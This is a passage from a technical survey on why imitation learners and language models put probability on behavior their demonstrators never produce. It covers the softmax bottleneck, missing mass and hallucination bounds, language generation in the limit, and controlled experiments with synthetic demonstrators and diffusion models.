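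They also prove that no method that fits the model one position at a time can avoid the growth in general, even if it knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities up to that position. The proof uses a class whose best model is within 2⁻ᴴ of the demonstrator, where H is the length. At 100 tokens that distance is about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred times as much is still negligible. The theorem therefore rules out a better general guarantee but doesn't show that the growth is large in practice.

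A second barrier applies to every efficient algorithm, including those that don't work token by token. If, as cryptographers commonly assume, nobody can efficiently learn a hidden parity rule from noisy examples, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor for all softmax models with fixed features. (A parity rule depends on whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones.) The result does not rule out a factor such as the square root of the length. For a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens at once and divides the factor by K, but the computation it needs rises steeply with K.

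The hardness result does not cover learners that can see the demonstrator's probabilities as well as its actions. For these learners, simpler objectives achieve a constant factor, though nobody knows how to optimize them efficiently. This could help when one model copies another, but records of human behavior don't include the probabilities of the actions.

### Covering every mode

In the example of the first form, maximum likelihood gives probability to undemonstrated behavior to avoid a very large loss on a rare case. A model can also give too little probability to behavior that the demonstrator does produce. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a coverage profile, the share of the demonstrator's behavior to which the model gives at most 1/N of its true probability. The profile matters for methods that draw many responses and keep the best, because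 a response that the model underweights by a factor of N takes about N times as many draws to find.

Their Proposition E.1 again uses a class of two models. Suppose a clerk answers half of all routine letters and files the other half. One letter in 2,000 contains a threat, and the clerk reports half of these to the police and files the rest. The first model handles threats exactly as the clerk does but answers only 45.25% of routine letters. It never gives an action less than 90% of the probability the clerk gives it. The second model matches the clerk on routine letters but reports only one threat in two million.

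The first model's forward KL is 0.0045 nats and the second's is 0.0033, so maximum likelihood with plenty of data selects the second model, which almost never reports a threat. Its error on threats is very large, but threats are rare, while the first model's small error affects nearly every letter. Even if the second model reported only one threat in two trillion, a rate a million times lower, maximum likelihood would still select it as long as fewer than about one letter in 3,000 contained a threat.

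A maximum-likelihood learner can therefore give very little probability to one of the demonstrator's modes, though not zero, because a single recorded example from that mode would then make the loss infinite. The common shorthand that maximum likelihood "must cover every mode" is too strong.

Neglect adds no off-support mass to a single decision, since the clerk often files threats. Over many decisions, it can still produce conduct that no person would show. The clerk would file 100 threats in a row with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, but the selected model does so almost every time.

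Chen and colleagues prove that the forward KL limits how much demonstrator behavior a model can neglect. The share that the model underweights by a factor of N or more is at most the forward KL divided by (ln N − 1 + 1/N). For the selected model and N = 1,000,000, the bound is 0.0256% of the clerk's actions, and the true share is 0.025%. But in one of their experiments, a network that learned to find paths through graphs kept improving in forward KL while its coverage got worse.

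Maximum likelihood misses less of the demonstrator's behavior if the model class is convex. In the clerk's case, a convex class also contains every mixture of the two models. The best mixture puts about 16% of its weight on the model that handles threats correctly and reports about 8% of threats, which is far below the clerk's 50% but about 160,000 times the rate without mixing. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, given a convex class and enough data, maximum likelihood selects a model whose coverage is nearly as good as that of the class member with the lowest forward KL. They also describe selection methods that compare models directly on coverage and work for non-convex classes.

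Standard language models do not form a convex class. The one-dimensional softmax from the panel example can put almost all its probability on "yes" or almost all on "no", but it can give the two equal probability only by also giving "maybe" a third.

### The softmax bottleneck

That example held the token vectors fixed. With only one context to fit, training could avoid the limit by moving the vector for "maybe". The limit becomes unavoidable when the same token vectors have to fit many contexts.

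*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proves this by treating language as a large matrix with a row for every context, a column for every token, and the logarithm of the true probability in each cell. A model's scores form a matrix of the same shape. Because the context and token vectors have only d numbers each, this matrix has rank at most d, which means every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. Adding a constant to all the scores in a row does not change the probabilities, and doing this across the matrix changes its rank by at most one. If the true matrix has a rank above d + 1, the model must therefore get the next-token distribution wrong in at least one context, no matter how powerful the rest of the network is.

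The theorem shows when a model can't match the true distribution. It doesn't show that the model gives probability to tokens outside that distribution's support, because Yang and colleagues assume that every token has a nonzero true probability in every context. It also doesn't give the size or direction of the error. They couldn't prove that natural language has a high rank, because nobody has the true probabilities. They argue that it does because next-word probabilities depend so finely on context. For example, "Korea" is likely after "north" in a report on international politics but not in a textbook on American history.

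They also tested a remedy that averages the probabilities from several softmaxes. This can raise the rank, unlike averaging the context vectors before a single softmax. On a standard collection of news text, the change lowered the loss by 0.05 nats per word in a network of about the same size. This fits their hypothesis, but the averaging could also have helped for other reasons.

Where the misplaced probability goes seems to depend on the geometry of the word vectors. In *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, Chang and McCallum (2022) give the example of a jester who debates whether to bow to the king or the woman first and decides on one of them. The ideal next-word distribution gives "king" and "woman" 40% each. In their illustration, GPT-2 gives 50% to "woman", 20% to "queen" and 10% to "man".

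As *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) explains, the vectors for these four words form something like a parallelogram. If it were exact, the vectors for "king" and "woman" would have the same sum as those for "queen" and "man". The scores would then have equal sums too, in every context, and after the softmax

q(king) × q(woman) = q(queen) × q(man)

If the word vectors for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" form a parallelogram, a model that gives "king" and "woman" equal probability must give "queen" and "man" at least as much in total. "King" and "woman" can therefore get at most 25% each. If the training text always continues with "king" or "woman", equally often, a model fit by maximum likelihood would put half of its probability on "queen" and "man", which fit the sentence grammatically but which nobody wrote there. This is an extreme case, because real word vectors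 only approximate a parallelogram.

Recent papers differ on how much the limit on expressible distributions matters. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes it as a partial impediment in practice. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, consider it weaker than it looks. They prove that, for a vocabulary of any size, two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision. But their proof is about vectors that someone could choose, whereas the parallelogram concerns vectors that training produces. The proof also leaves open where the rest of the probability goes.

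Godey and Artzi think the bottleneck does most of its harm during training. The error signal has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the last layer compresses it to the model's much smaller dimension before passing it to the rest of the network. In five families of language models, this removed 95–99% of the signal's size. They also trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the last layer, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model matched the lowest-rank model's final loss with a sixteenth of the training data. The comparison doesn't separate what the low-rank models couldn't express from what they could express but failed to learn.

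A second experiment does separate the two. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol, so any switch between symbols is off-support. Their network could represent this language almost perfectly at every vocabulary size they tried. With 16,384 symbols, the sample they print repeats its symbol throughout. With 131,072 symbols, the network did not converge properly at any learning rate they tested, and the printed sample keeps switching symbols. The off-support mass here comes from imperfect training, so it is estimation error, even though the narrow last layer caused the training problem.

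## Theorems on behavior the data neither shows nor rules out

An imitator can assign substantial probability to behavior no person would produce, even when the model class contains the demonstrator and training finds the best possible fit. This happens when people know the right answer to a question, and so give only that answer, but the training data don't provide enough information for the model to distinguish it from wrong ones.

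### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a corpus contains ten sentences that state someone's birthday. Four are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and three are about people who appear only once. The missing mass is the chance that the next such sentence is about someone the corpus doesn't mention. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of sentences about people who appear only once, which is 3 out of 10.

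Setting aside one of the ten sentences at random and treating the other nine as the corpus shows why this works. The removed sentence is about a new person exactly when its subject appears only once in the ten, which has probability 3/10. Averaged over possible corpora, the estimate therefore equals the average missing mass of a corpus one sentence shorter. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many people there are.

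Ten sentences are too few for a reliable estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a guarantee from earlier statistical work: with 99% confidence, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the missing mass for 10,000 observations, and within 0.6 points for a million.

A model has to reserve probability for sentences about new people. If nothing in the corpus bears on a new person's birthday, the forecast with the lowest expected log loss gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. If the people who write such sentences always get the date right, the 364 wrong dates are outside the support. A missing mass of 30% then produces an off-support mass of 30% × 364/365, or 29.9%.

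This is estimation error, and a larger model class would not reduce it. It also does not contradict the previous section's guarantee for classes that contain the demonstrator. For M people, there are 365ᴹ possible tables of birthdays, so the logarithm of the number of models is 5.9 × M. The guarantee therefore gives no useful bound on off-support mass until the corpus has about twelve sentences per person.

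### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result. They divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and they assume that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability q gives to E. People never produce errors in this setting, so err is part of the off-support mass. (Any remaining off-support mass is on valid strings that nobody would write.)

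The proof compares generating text with a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test examples come from the demonstrator distribution p and are valid. The other half are errors, each equally likely. Any language model can serve as a classifier here by accepting a string if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_iiv is the share of examples it misclassifies, then

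err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term measures miscalibration. If A is the set of strings the classifier accepts, δ is the difference between the total probability of A under q and under p.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept an error, which happens only if the model gave that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so an accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier can also reject a valid string, which counts in the test at half its human probability. The model gives the rejected strings the same total probability as people do, to within δ. It gives each rejected valid string at most 1/|E|, so these strings get at most |V|/|E| together, and the rest of the total is on errors.

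If one person's birthday is missing from the corpus, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 puts them all below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test examples. No string is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The lower bound on the error rate is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

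The bound also suggests which errors to expect. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models rarely misspell words. Correct and incorrect spellings are easy to tell apart, so err_iiv is low and the bound forces few or no misspellings. Where valid and invalid strings look alike, the forced errors are fluent, plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. These differ from the scattered nonsense that would come from the nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary that Hewitt and colleagues describe.

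### Why log loss favors calibration

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every string in A by a factor s and rescale so that the total is one. At s = 1, the slope of the average log loss with respect to s is

q(A) − p(A)

The size of this slope is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has δ = 0, provided its class allows that change. Zucchet and Linderman's entropy identity has a similar proof, in which all the scores change together. δ = 0 is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every string the same probability also meets it.

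A model that only recites its training corpus makes no errors in this setting, which the bound allows because the model is miscalibrated. It puts all of its probability on strings in the corpus, but the corpus covers only part of what people will write next. The calibration error δ equals the probability of the rest, the missing mass. The classifier rejects every valid string outside the corpus, so 2 · err_iiv also equals the missing mass, and the two terms cancel. But such a model has infinite log loss on new text.

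Some evidence suggests that ordinary pretraining produces calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterward. This test is coarser than the theorem needs because it covers four answer letters rather than whole strings.

### When the model class is too weak

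The same inequality covers capacity error. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the class can achieve with any threshold. Since err_iiv cannot be below opt, a class that separates valid from invalid strings badly must also generate errors. For multiple-choice questions with one valid answer among C, Kalai and colleagues prove a version that needs no calibration:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt

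Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. The prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", and the possible continuations are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give each continuation the same probability after both. If it gives "her mind" probability r, it is wrong with probability 1 − r after the first prompt and r after the second. When the prompts are equally common, the average error rate is 1/2 for any r. The formula also gives 1/2, with C = 2 and opt = 1/2.

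Unlike with the birthdays, more data would not help the trigram model, but a longer context would. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a similar weakness explains a more recent failure. In ten trials, the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, counted one. Assuming the two had similar training data, the researchers conclude that V3 is a poorer model for this task. Counting letters is difficult partly because these models receive words as multi-letter tokens, not as individual letters.

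### Facts that appear once

The birthday argument becomes a theorem if the facts are truly arbitrary. In this setting, each prompt has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. People either give that answer or say "I don't know", which also counts as valid. Let sr be the singleton rate, the number of prompts that people answer exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. With probability at least 99%, any learning algorithm has

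err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. The proof relies on the order of events. What the algorithm learned cannot depend on answers it never saw, so we may imagine nature choosing those answers after training ends. Any classifier then has an even chance of getting them right.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above sr. It memorizes the answers in the data and guesses evenly among the possible answers to other questions, while saying "I don't know" as often as people do. Suppose sr is 20%, meaning that 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once. With 100 million examples, a calibrated model's error rate is at least 18.0%, and this algorithm's is at most 20.1%. With a million examples, the lower bound falls to 7.7%.

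These percentages apply to statements of this kind, not to all the text a model produces. They also assume that people never state a wrong birthday. Real text does contain wrong birthdays, so some false statements are within the support. The next section covers experiments with invented facts that test how well the singleton rate predicts errors.

### Abstaining, or giving up calibration

A model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues agree and reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for language models in general. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic and otherwise abstains would never hallucinate. Their bound applies to base models, which are trained only to match a corpus.

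An imitator that often abstains, though, differs from the people it copies. Someone who writes an obituary usually knows the date of birth, and someone who doesn't has little reason to write that they don't. Suppose people always state the date, and a model abstains 99% of the time when it has no record of the person. Its probability for the true date falls from 1/365 to 1/36,500, which adds 4.6 nats to the loss on every such sentence, so maximum likelihood favors guessing. As with Christiano's robot, which stacks blocks slowly, the demonstrators don't give the response a user would want.

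Later training can reward abstention, but developers often don't measure it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

The other possible solution, to stop matching human frequencies, doesn't help if the model still produces any new statements, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They use Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, in which a statement counts as a fact if it is in the support of the distribution that produced the documents, so their theorems are directly about off-support mass. They assume that there are at most K facts, a tiny share of all possible statements, and that, given the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts.

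An unseen statement is then a fact with probability at most K/|U|, where |U| is the number of unseen statements. If that ratio is one in a thousand, on average at least 99.9% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements is on false ones, whether or not the model is calibrated. Das and Srivastava show that more data can't eliminate hallucination in any model that keeps giving probability to unseen statements. The original framework left this open, because the bound that used only these two assumptions became vacuous once the corpus was large enough.

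This result depends mainly on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly state sums it never saw. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that the theory covers arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, but not systematic facts, which follow from rules. The theorem doesn't address how much of what a language model says is new and arbitrary, which is an empirical question.

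More data helps with a fixed stock of facts if people repeat them. If N sentences are spread evenly at random over M people, the missing mass is about e^(−N/M), which is 37% with an average of one sentence per person and 0.7% with five. Real text mentions a few people constantly and a great many hardly ever, so the missing mass falls much more slowly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that good enough data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination negligible, whether or not anyone could realistically assemble such data.

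### Learning what is valid from examples alone

The results so far rely on facts chosen at random. Separate work on language generation in the limit uses no probabilities and studies whether a learner can ever stop producing invalid behavior.

Suppose a cashier accepts any whole-dollar deposit and pays withdrawals up to some limit, or perhaps without one. A learner sees accepted transactions one at a time and never sees a refusal. After each one, it must name a new transaction that the cashier would accept.

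In the general model, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024, a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary picks one language from a countable list of candidates and reveals its strings in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, everything it outputs is valid and new. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list. In the cashier example, the learner can easily succeed by naming only deposits.

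Working out the cashier's rule is much harder, because the limit might always be just above the largest withdrawal so far. Gold and Angluin showed decades ago that no learner can identify the true language for most interesting lists of candidate languages.

A learner that names only deposits makes no mistakes but leaves out half of the cashier's job. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether a learner can avoid both faults, given independent random samples from the true language. They call a learner consistent if, with enough data, it gives zero probability to every invalid string. It has breadth if it gives some probability to every valid string it has not yet seen. They prove that when the candidate languages are not identifiable, no model that generates text token by token can achieve both. Other researchers later removed the restriction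 to token-by-token models.

The cashier shows why, in the simpler version where an adversary chooses the order. Suppose a learner had both properties for every possible rule:

1. The adversary reveals only transactions allowed under a $1 limit until the learner's support matches that rule.
2. It then reveals a $2 withdrawal and keeps to a $2 limit until the learner matches that rule.
3. It continues in the same way with $3, $4 and so on.

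In the end, the adversary has revealed every deposit and every withdrawal, so the true rule is "no limit". But the learner went back to a finite limit infinitely many times, so it never settled on the true rule.

Kalavasis and colleagues connect breadth with a finite forward KL and consistency with a finite reverse KL. Maximum likelihood needs a finite forward KL, so it favors breadth. A learner that achieves breadth for every rule the cashier might follow must fail to become consistent for at least one of them.

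The theorem doesn't quantify the probability left on invalid strings. A single invalid string with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ violates consistency, and a softmax violates it automatically. The theorem is therefore less informative about how often an imitator misbehaves than its wording suggests. It does show that the obstacle is in the data and would remain even for a model that could represent exact zeros.

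Kalavasis and colleagues also show that the same impossibility holds for consistent learners that may miss finitely many valid strings, if their support must eventually stop changing. With examples of both valid and invalid strings, however, a learner can achieve consistency and breadth for every countable list. For the cashier, one refused withdrawal shows that there is a limit and that it is below the amount refused. Recordings of what people do contain few such refusals, which is a reason to expect feedback after pretraining to provide information that imitation cannot.

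### How much a valid learner can cover

A learner that doesn't have to produce every valid string can do better. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) puts the valid strings in a fixed order and measures what share of the first N the learner ever outputs. The lower density is the lowest level this share keeps returning to as N grows. The paper gives an algorithm that eventually outputs only valid strings and has a lower density of at least 1/8 for every countable list of candidate languages.

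*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raises this to 1/2. No learner can guarantee more, because the adversary can always reveal the first string that neither side has produced. If the adversary reveals only a part of the language whose lower density is α, the learner can still achieve α/2.

These results don't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because they count everything the learner has ever output and allow a finite number of errors. In the cashier example, each time the learner sees a record withdrawal, it can try a batch of larger ones. If the cashier has a limit, the records eventually stop and so do the improper payments, though nobody can say in advance how many there will be. If there is no limit, the batches cover more and more of what the cashier would do.

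The density also depends on which strings come early in the order. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains that the order specifies which strings count as important. A learner with good average coverage can still leave large gaps, such as a whole topic it never writes about. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the guarantee of one half holds for average coverage whatever the candidates are, but that coverage of every large region can depend on how the candidates are related.

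Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, work out the best possible regional coverage. For strings arranged along a line, it ranges from 0 to 1/2 depending on the candidate languages, and one learner can achieve the best value for every candidate at once. Language models represent text as points in a space of many dimensions. In two or more dimensions, there may be no single best learner, because covering one candidate as well as possible can mean covering another less well. Someone designing an imitator that must eventually stop making errors may thus have to choose which whole regions of valid behavior it will neglect.

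### Error rates in place of limits

A guarantee that a learner's output will eventually be valid is weak in practice, because a learner can produce 10¹⁰⁰ invalid strings before its first valid one and still succeed in the limit. The model has no distribution over situations, so it doesn't define the probability of an error at any particular time.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the learner make errors forever but limit the long-run share of steps that are errors. This makes a difference only when there are too many candidate languages to put in a list, even an infinite one. For every rate above zero, up to 100%, they construct a collection of languages for which the learner can achieve that error rate but no lower one. There is also a collection for which a learner can stop making errors after some finite time while covering a vanishing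 share of the language, and allowing it more errors would not let it guarantee covering more.

They also prove that, for some collections, an adversary can prevent a learner from ever producing a valid new string. The arbitrary facts from earlier in this section are an example. In an endless list of customers whose account numbers can be any length, the adversary can choose each number after the learner has guessed it, so every guess is wrong.

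Panigrahi and colleagues designed the collections in these theorems to produce these error rates, so the rates are not estimates for language models. The rates also count steps rather than distinct strings, so a learner that repeats a few safe answers can have a low error rate even if most of its distinct outputs are invalid. For this reason, Panigrahi and colleagues also study learners that are not allowed to repeat themselves, and find the same range of unavoidable error rates.

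*PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) returns to finite samples. The learner receives random valid strings and must produce a sampler within a chosen total variation distance of the true distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the true distribution give to any set of strings. The off-support mass can't exceed it, so at a distance of 1%, at most 1% of outputs are invalid. If we ignore computing time, the number of examples a learner needs grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of valid and invalid strings the candidate rules can produce. Arbitrary facts take so many examples because they have a high VC dimension.

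The true distribution in this model gives every valid string the same probability. Human behavior is far less even, so the sample sizes don't carry over to it. But the model shows that computation can be a separate obstacle. Under a cryptographic assumption about digital signatures, Kalavasis and colleagues construct a class of rules for which it is easy to find a rule that fits any set of labeled examples, and easy to sample from any known rule, but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from valid examples to sample accurately from every rule in the class.

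## Experiments in which the true behavior is known

To measure how much probability an imitator gives to undemonstrated behavior, researchers need either the demonstrator's exact probabilities or a reliable test of what the demonstrator never does. They seldom have either for human behavior, so some build the demonstrator themselves, and others study activities with strict rules, such as chess.

### Passing a tree on the left or the right

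In the driving example of Ke and colleagues, the demonstrators steer left around a tree half the time and right the other half. The learner draws its steering angle from a Gaussian with a fixed variance. As with the narrow Gaussians fitted to two peaks, the best fit under forward KL is centered between the two routes, so the learner drives into the tree.

Ke and colleagues reduced the problem to three actions: left, right and straight ahead. The demonstrator goes left or right with equal probability. The learner can choose from only three policies: always left, always right, and a mixed policy that goes left with probability ε, right with probability ε, and otherwise straight ahead. Ke and colleagues calculated the exact divergence of every policy, so any error comes from the learner's limited set of policies.

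The forward KL is infinite for "always left" and "always right", because each policy omits an action the demonstrator takes half of the time. For the mixed policy it is ln(1/(2ε)), which is finite for any ε > 0. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the mixed policy even at ε = 0.01, where that policy drives straight ahead 98% of the time. The reverse KL is 0.69 nats for "always left" and infinite for the mixed policy if that policy ever drives straight ahead.

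They also examined the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. A popular method called GAIL minimizes it by training a second network to tell the learner's behavior from the demonstrator's. With these three actions, minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence produces the mixed policy only if that policy goes straight ahead less than half the time. In a second test, on a 3 × 3 grid with an undesirable center square, minimizing either the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence produced a policy between the two demonstrated routes, while minimizing the reverse KL produced one of the routes.

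The three-action class leaves out the obvious policy of flipping a coin between left and right. A softmax over the three actions could represent this policy almost perfectly, and the coin flip would then minimize all three divergences. The calculation shows what each objective does when the class is too small, but not how often real classes are too small in this way. Ke and colleagues also ran larger tests with simulated robots, but the demonstrations had only one mode, and the researchers had to mix in some of the task's true reward to make training reliable.

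Mode covering may also explain less of behavior cloning's poor performance than the tree suggests. Methods such as GAIL often do better with few demonstrations. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* points out that they use more mode-seeking divergences than behavior cloning and also match how often the demonstrator visits each situation. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a method that matches these frequencies but keeps the forward KL. They concluded from simulated robot tasks that matching the frequencies contributes most to the advantage. Behavior cloning only learns what to do in situations the demonstrators met, so one small mistake can take the learner somewhere the data don't cover.

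### A language model as the demonstrator

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) studied a case in which the model class does contain the demonstrator. They trained a GPT-2 medium network from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated it as the true source of a language. Some of its sentences are strange, but it gives an exact probability for every string.

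They then sampled a million sentences from this network, trained new "student" networks on them, and compared the students' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences. The students were GPT-2 models of different sizes and an LSTM, an older type of network.

The students gave most of the fresh sentences too little probability. Some average shortfall in log probability was guaranteed, because the forward KL can't be negative. The informative findings are that the shortfall grew with rarity and that the students did not give the missing probability to the most common sentences.

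To find out where the probability missing from unusual sentences went, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. They scored the resulting 15 million strings with a GPT-2 medium student trained on 30 million sentences. The student's probabilities were about right for strings with a few changes and too high for strings with more. Strings of randomly chosen tokens also tended to get too much probability. The student therefore produces unusual but well-formed sentences too rarely and garbled ones too often.

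Because the demonstrator is a softmax model, it gives every string some probability, so this is overspread rather than off-support mass. The experiment measures errors on individual strings, not their sum, so we can't infer from it what share of the student's output is garbled.

The GPT-2 medium student has the same architecture as the demonstrator, so it could in principle copy it perfectly. (LeBrun and colleagues made the demonstrator's language less random by dividing its scores by a "temperature" of 0.85 before sampling, but a student can reproduce that by scaling its last layer.) After about five passes through the training sentences, the student gave them, even the rare ones, almost exactly their true probabilities, but it still gave too little probability to sentences it had not trained on. The overspread is therefore largely estimation error.

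The students' perplexities, which are the exponentials of their average loss per token, support this. With a million training sentences, GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 26.7 on the artificial language and GPT-2 medium had 25.4. With 30 million, GPT-2 medium reached 21.6 and GPT-2 large 21.3. Thirty times as much data lowered GPT-2 medium's perplexity by 3.8, about three times the 1.3 difference between small and medium at a million sentences.

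More data did not remove the error, however. In the run with 30 million sentences, the students trained on new sentences in every round. The error fell quickly at first and then almost stopped falling. Since GPT-2 medium can represent the demonstrator, its remaining error must come from imperfect training or too little data. A different training schedule might have lowered the error further.

LeBrun and colleagues also tested whether the errors on long sentences were the sum of ordinary errors on tokens, and found that they were larger. Multiplying the average error per token by the length of a text therefore understates the error for long sentences, at least in this setting.

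The students did worse on less random languages, and LeBrun and colleagues suspect that human languages are more structured than their artificial ones. The students also shared their demonstrator's architecture, an advantage that imitators of human text lack. Both differences suggest that ordinary language models could have larger errors. But these models also train on far more text than the students did, so the size of the error in this experiment doesn't apply to them.

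### Samples between the modes

Image generators provide a more visible example. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. At each step, a network estimates the noise, which is equivalent to estimating the slope of the log density. This slope, called the score, points toward more probable images.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow Gaussians, centered at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and then drew 100 million samples from the model. The true distribution would produce a number more than six standard deviations from every peak about once in 500 million draws, so a perfect copy would probably have produced none. The diffusion model generated numbers in the gaps between the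 peaks, but fewer of them farther from the peaks.

Image models have also produced things absent from their training data. Aithal and colleagues made 5,000 simple pictures that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the pictures generated by a model trained on this set had two of the same shape. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced some hands with missing or extra fingers. The researchers labeled 130 of its images and found 40 such hands, but those 130 may not be a random sample.

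When the researchers arranged 25 peaks in a square grid, the stray samples fell only between nearest neighbors. In the shapes experiment, the network's internal representation of a picture with two squares, one at the top and one at the bottom, lay between its representations of pictures with only one of those squares. This resembles the softmax example, in which "maybe" received probability because its vector lay between those for "yes" and "no".

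Aithal and colleagues trace the stray samples to the network's approximation of the score. Between two narrow peaks, the true score switches abruptly from pointing at one peak to pointing at the other. The network learns a smoother version, which leaves some samples between the peaks. When the researchers replaced the network's score with the true one and kept the rest of the sampling procedure, no samples fell there.

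Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested what makes the learned score too smooth. They used three peaks at 1, 1.5 and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.035. Penalizing large weights, which limits how complicated a function the network can represent, made the score smoother and produced more samples outside the support. Training on less data did the same. Capacity error and estimation error can therefore produce the same kind of stray sample, so inspecting the samples won't show which one is responsible.

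They also prove that a smooth score must leak. Let C be the lowest density on the edge of a high-density region, S the largest size of the score, and L the fastest rate at which the score changes with distance. At a distance d outside the region, the model's density is at least

C exp(−S·d − L·d²/2)

The log density is at least ln C at the edge. Moving outward, it can fall no faster than S at first, and the slope can steepen no faster than L. If S and L are small, the density must still be substantial a short way outside. The formula is only a lower bound, so a model with a large L may leak less, but need not. In experiments, penalizing smoothness during training reduced impossible samples by up to about 25%.

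Smoothing also helps a diffusion model generate new samples. A model with the exact score of its finite training set would reproduce the training examples. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) shows that, on simple datasets, a smoothed score instead produces points between them. This is desirable generalization when the examples lie in the same peak. Points between different peaks are errors in the three-Gaussian experiment, but they can be useful in images. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that interpolation between modes does not always count as hallucination, and cites work that steers a model toward desired combinations of attributes absent from its training data.

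These experiments are only indirect evidence about maximum likelihood, because the models minimized the squared error of their noise estimates, not the exact log loss. Aithal and colleagues repeated one experiment with a variational diffusion model, whose training loss is a bound on the log loss. That model produced far fewer samples between the peaks, especially with more data, but it still produced some.

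Stray samples can sometimes be detected. Late in sampling, the network's prediction of the final image changes much more for impossible images than for possible ones. In the shapes experiment, a filter based on this difference removed 95% of the impossible images and kept 95% of the others. If 5% of the images were impossible before filtering, the filter would reduce their share to about 0.3%.

### Testing the bound for facts that appear once

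In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data. They tested an earlier version of Kalai and colleagues' bound, under which a calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least about the singleton rate.

Their first demonstrator was a list of true film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They drew 10,000 records, with some repeated more than others, and fitted bigram models, which generate each item from the previous item alone. Such a model can produce a false record by joining the beginning of one true record to the end of another. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

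Under the bound, calibrated models would have produced nearly 100% false records at the highest singleton rates. The observed error rate of 50% is consistent with the theorem only if the models were badly miscalibrated there, and Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. The singleton rate alone therefore overestimates these models' errors by about a factor of two. Models that used more of the preceding items made fewer errors because they memorized more of the records.

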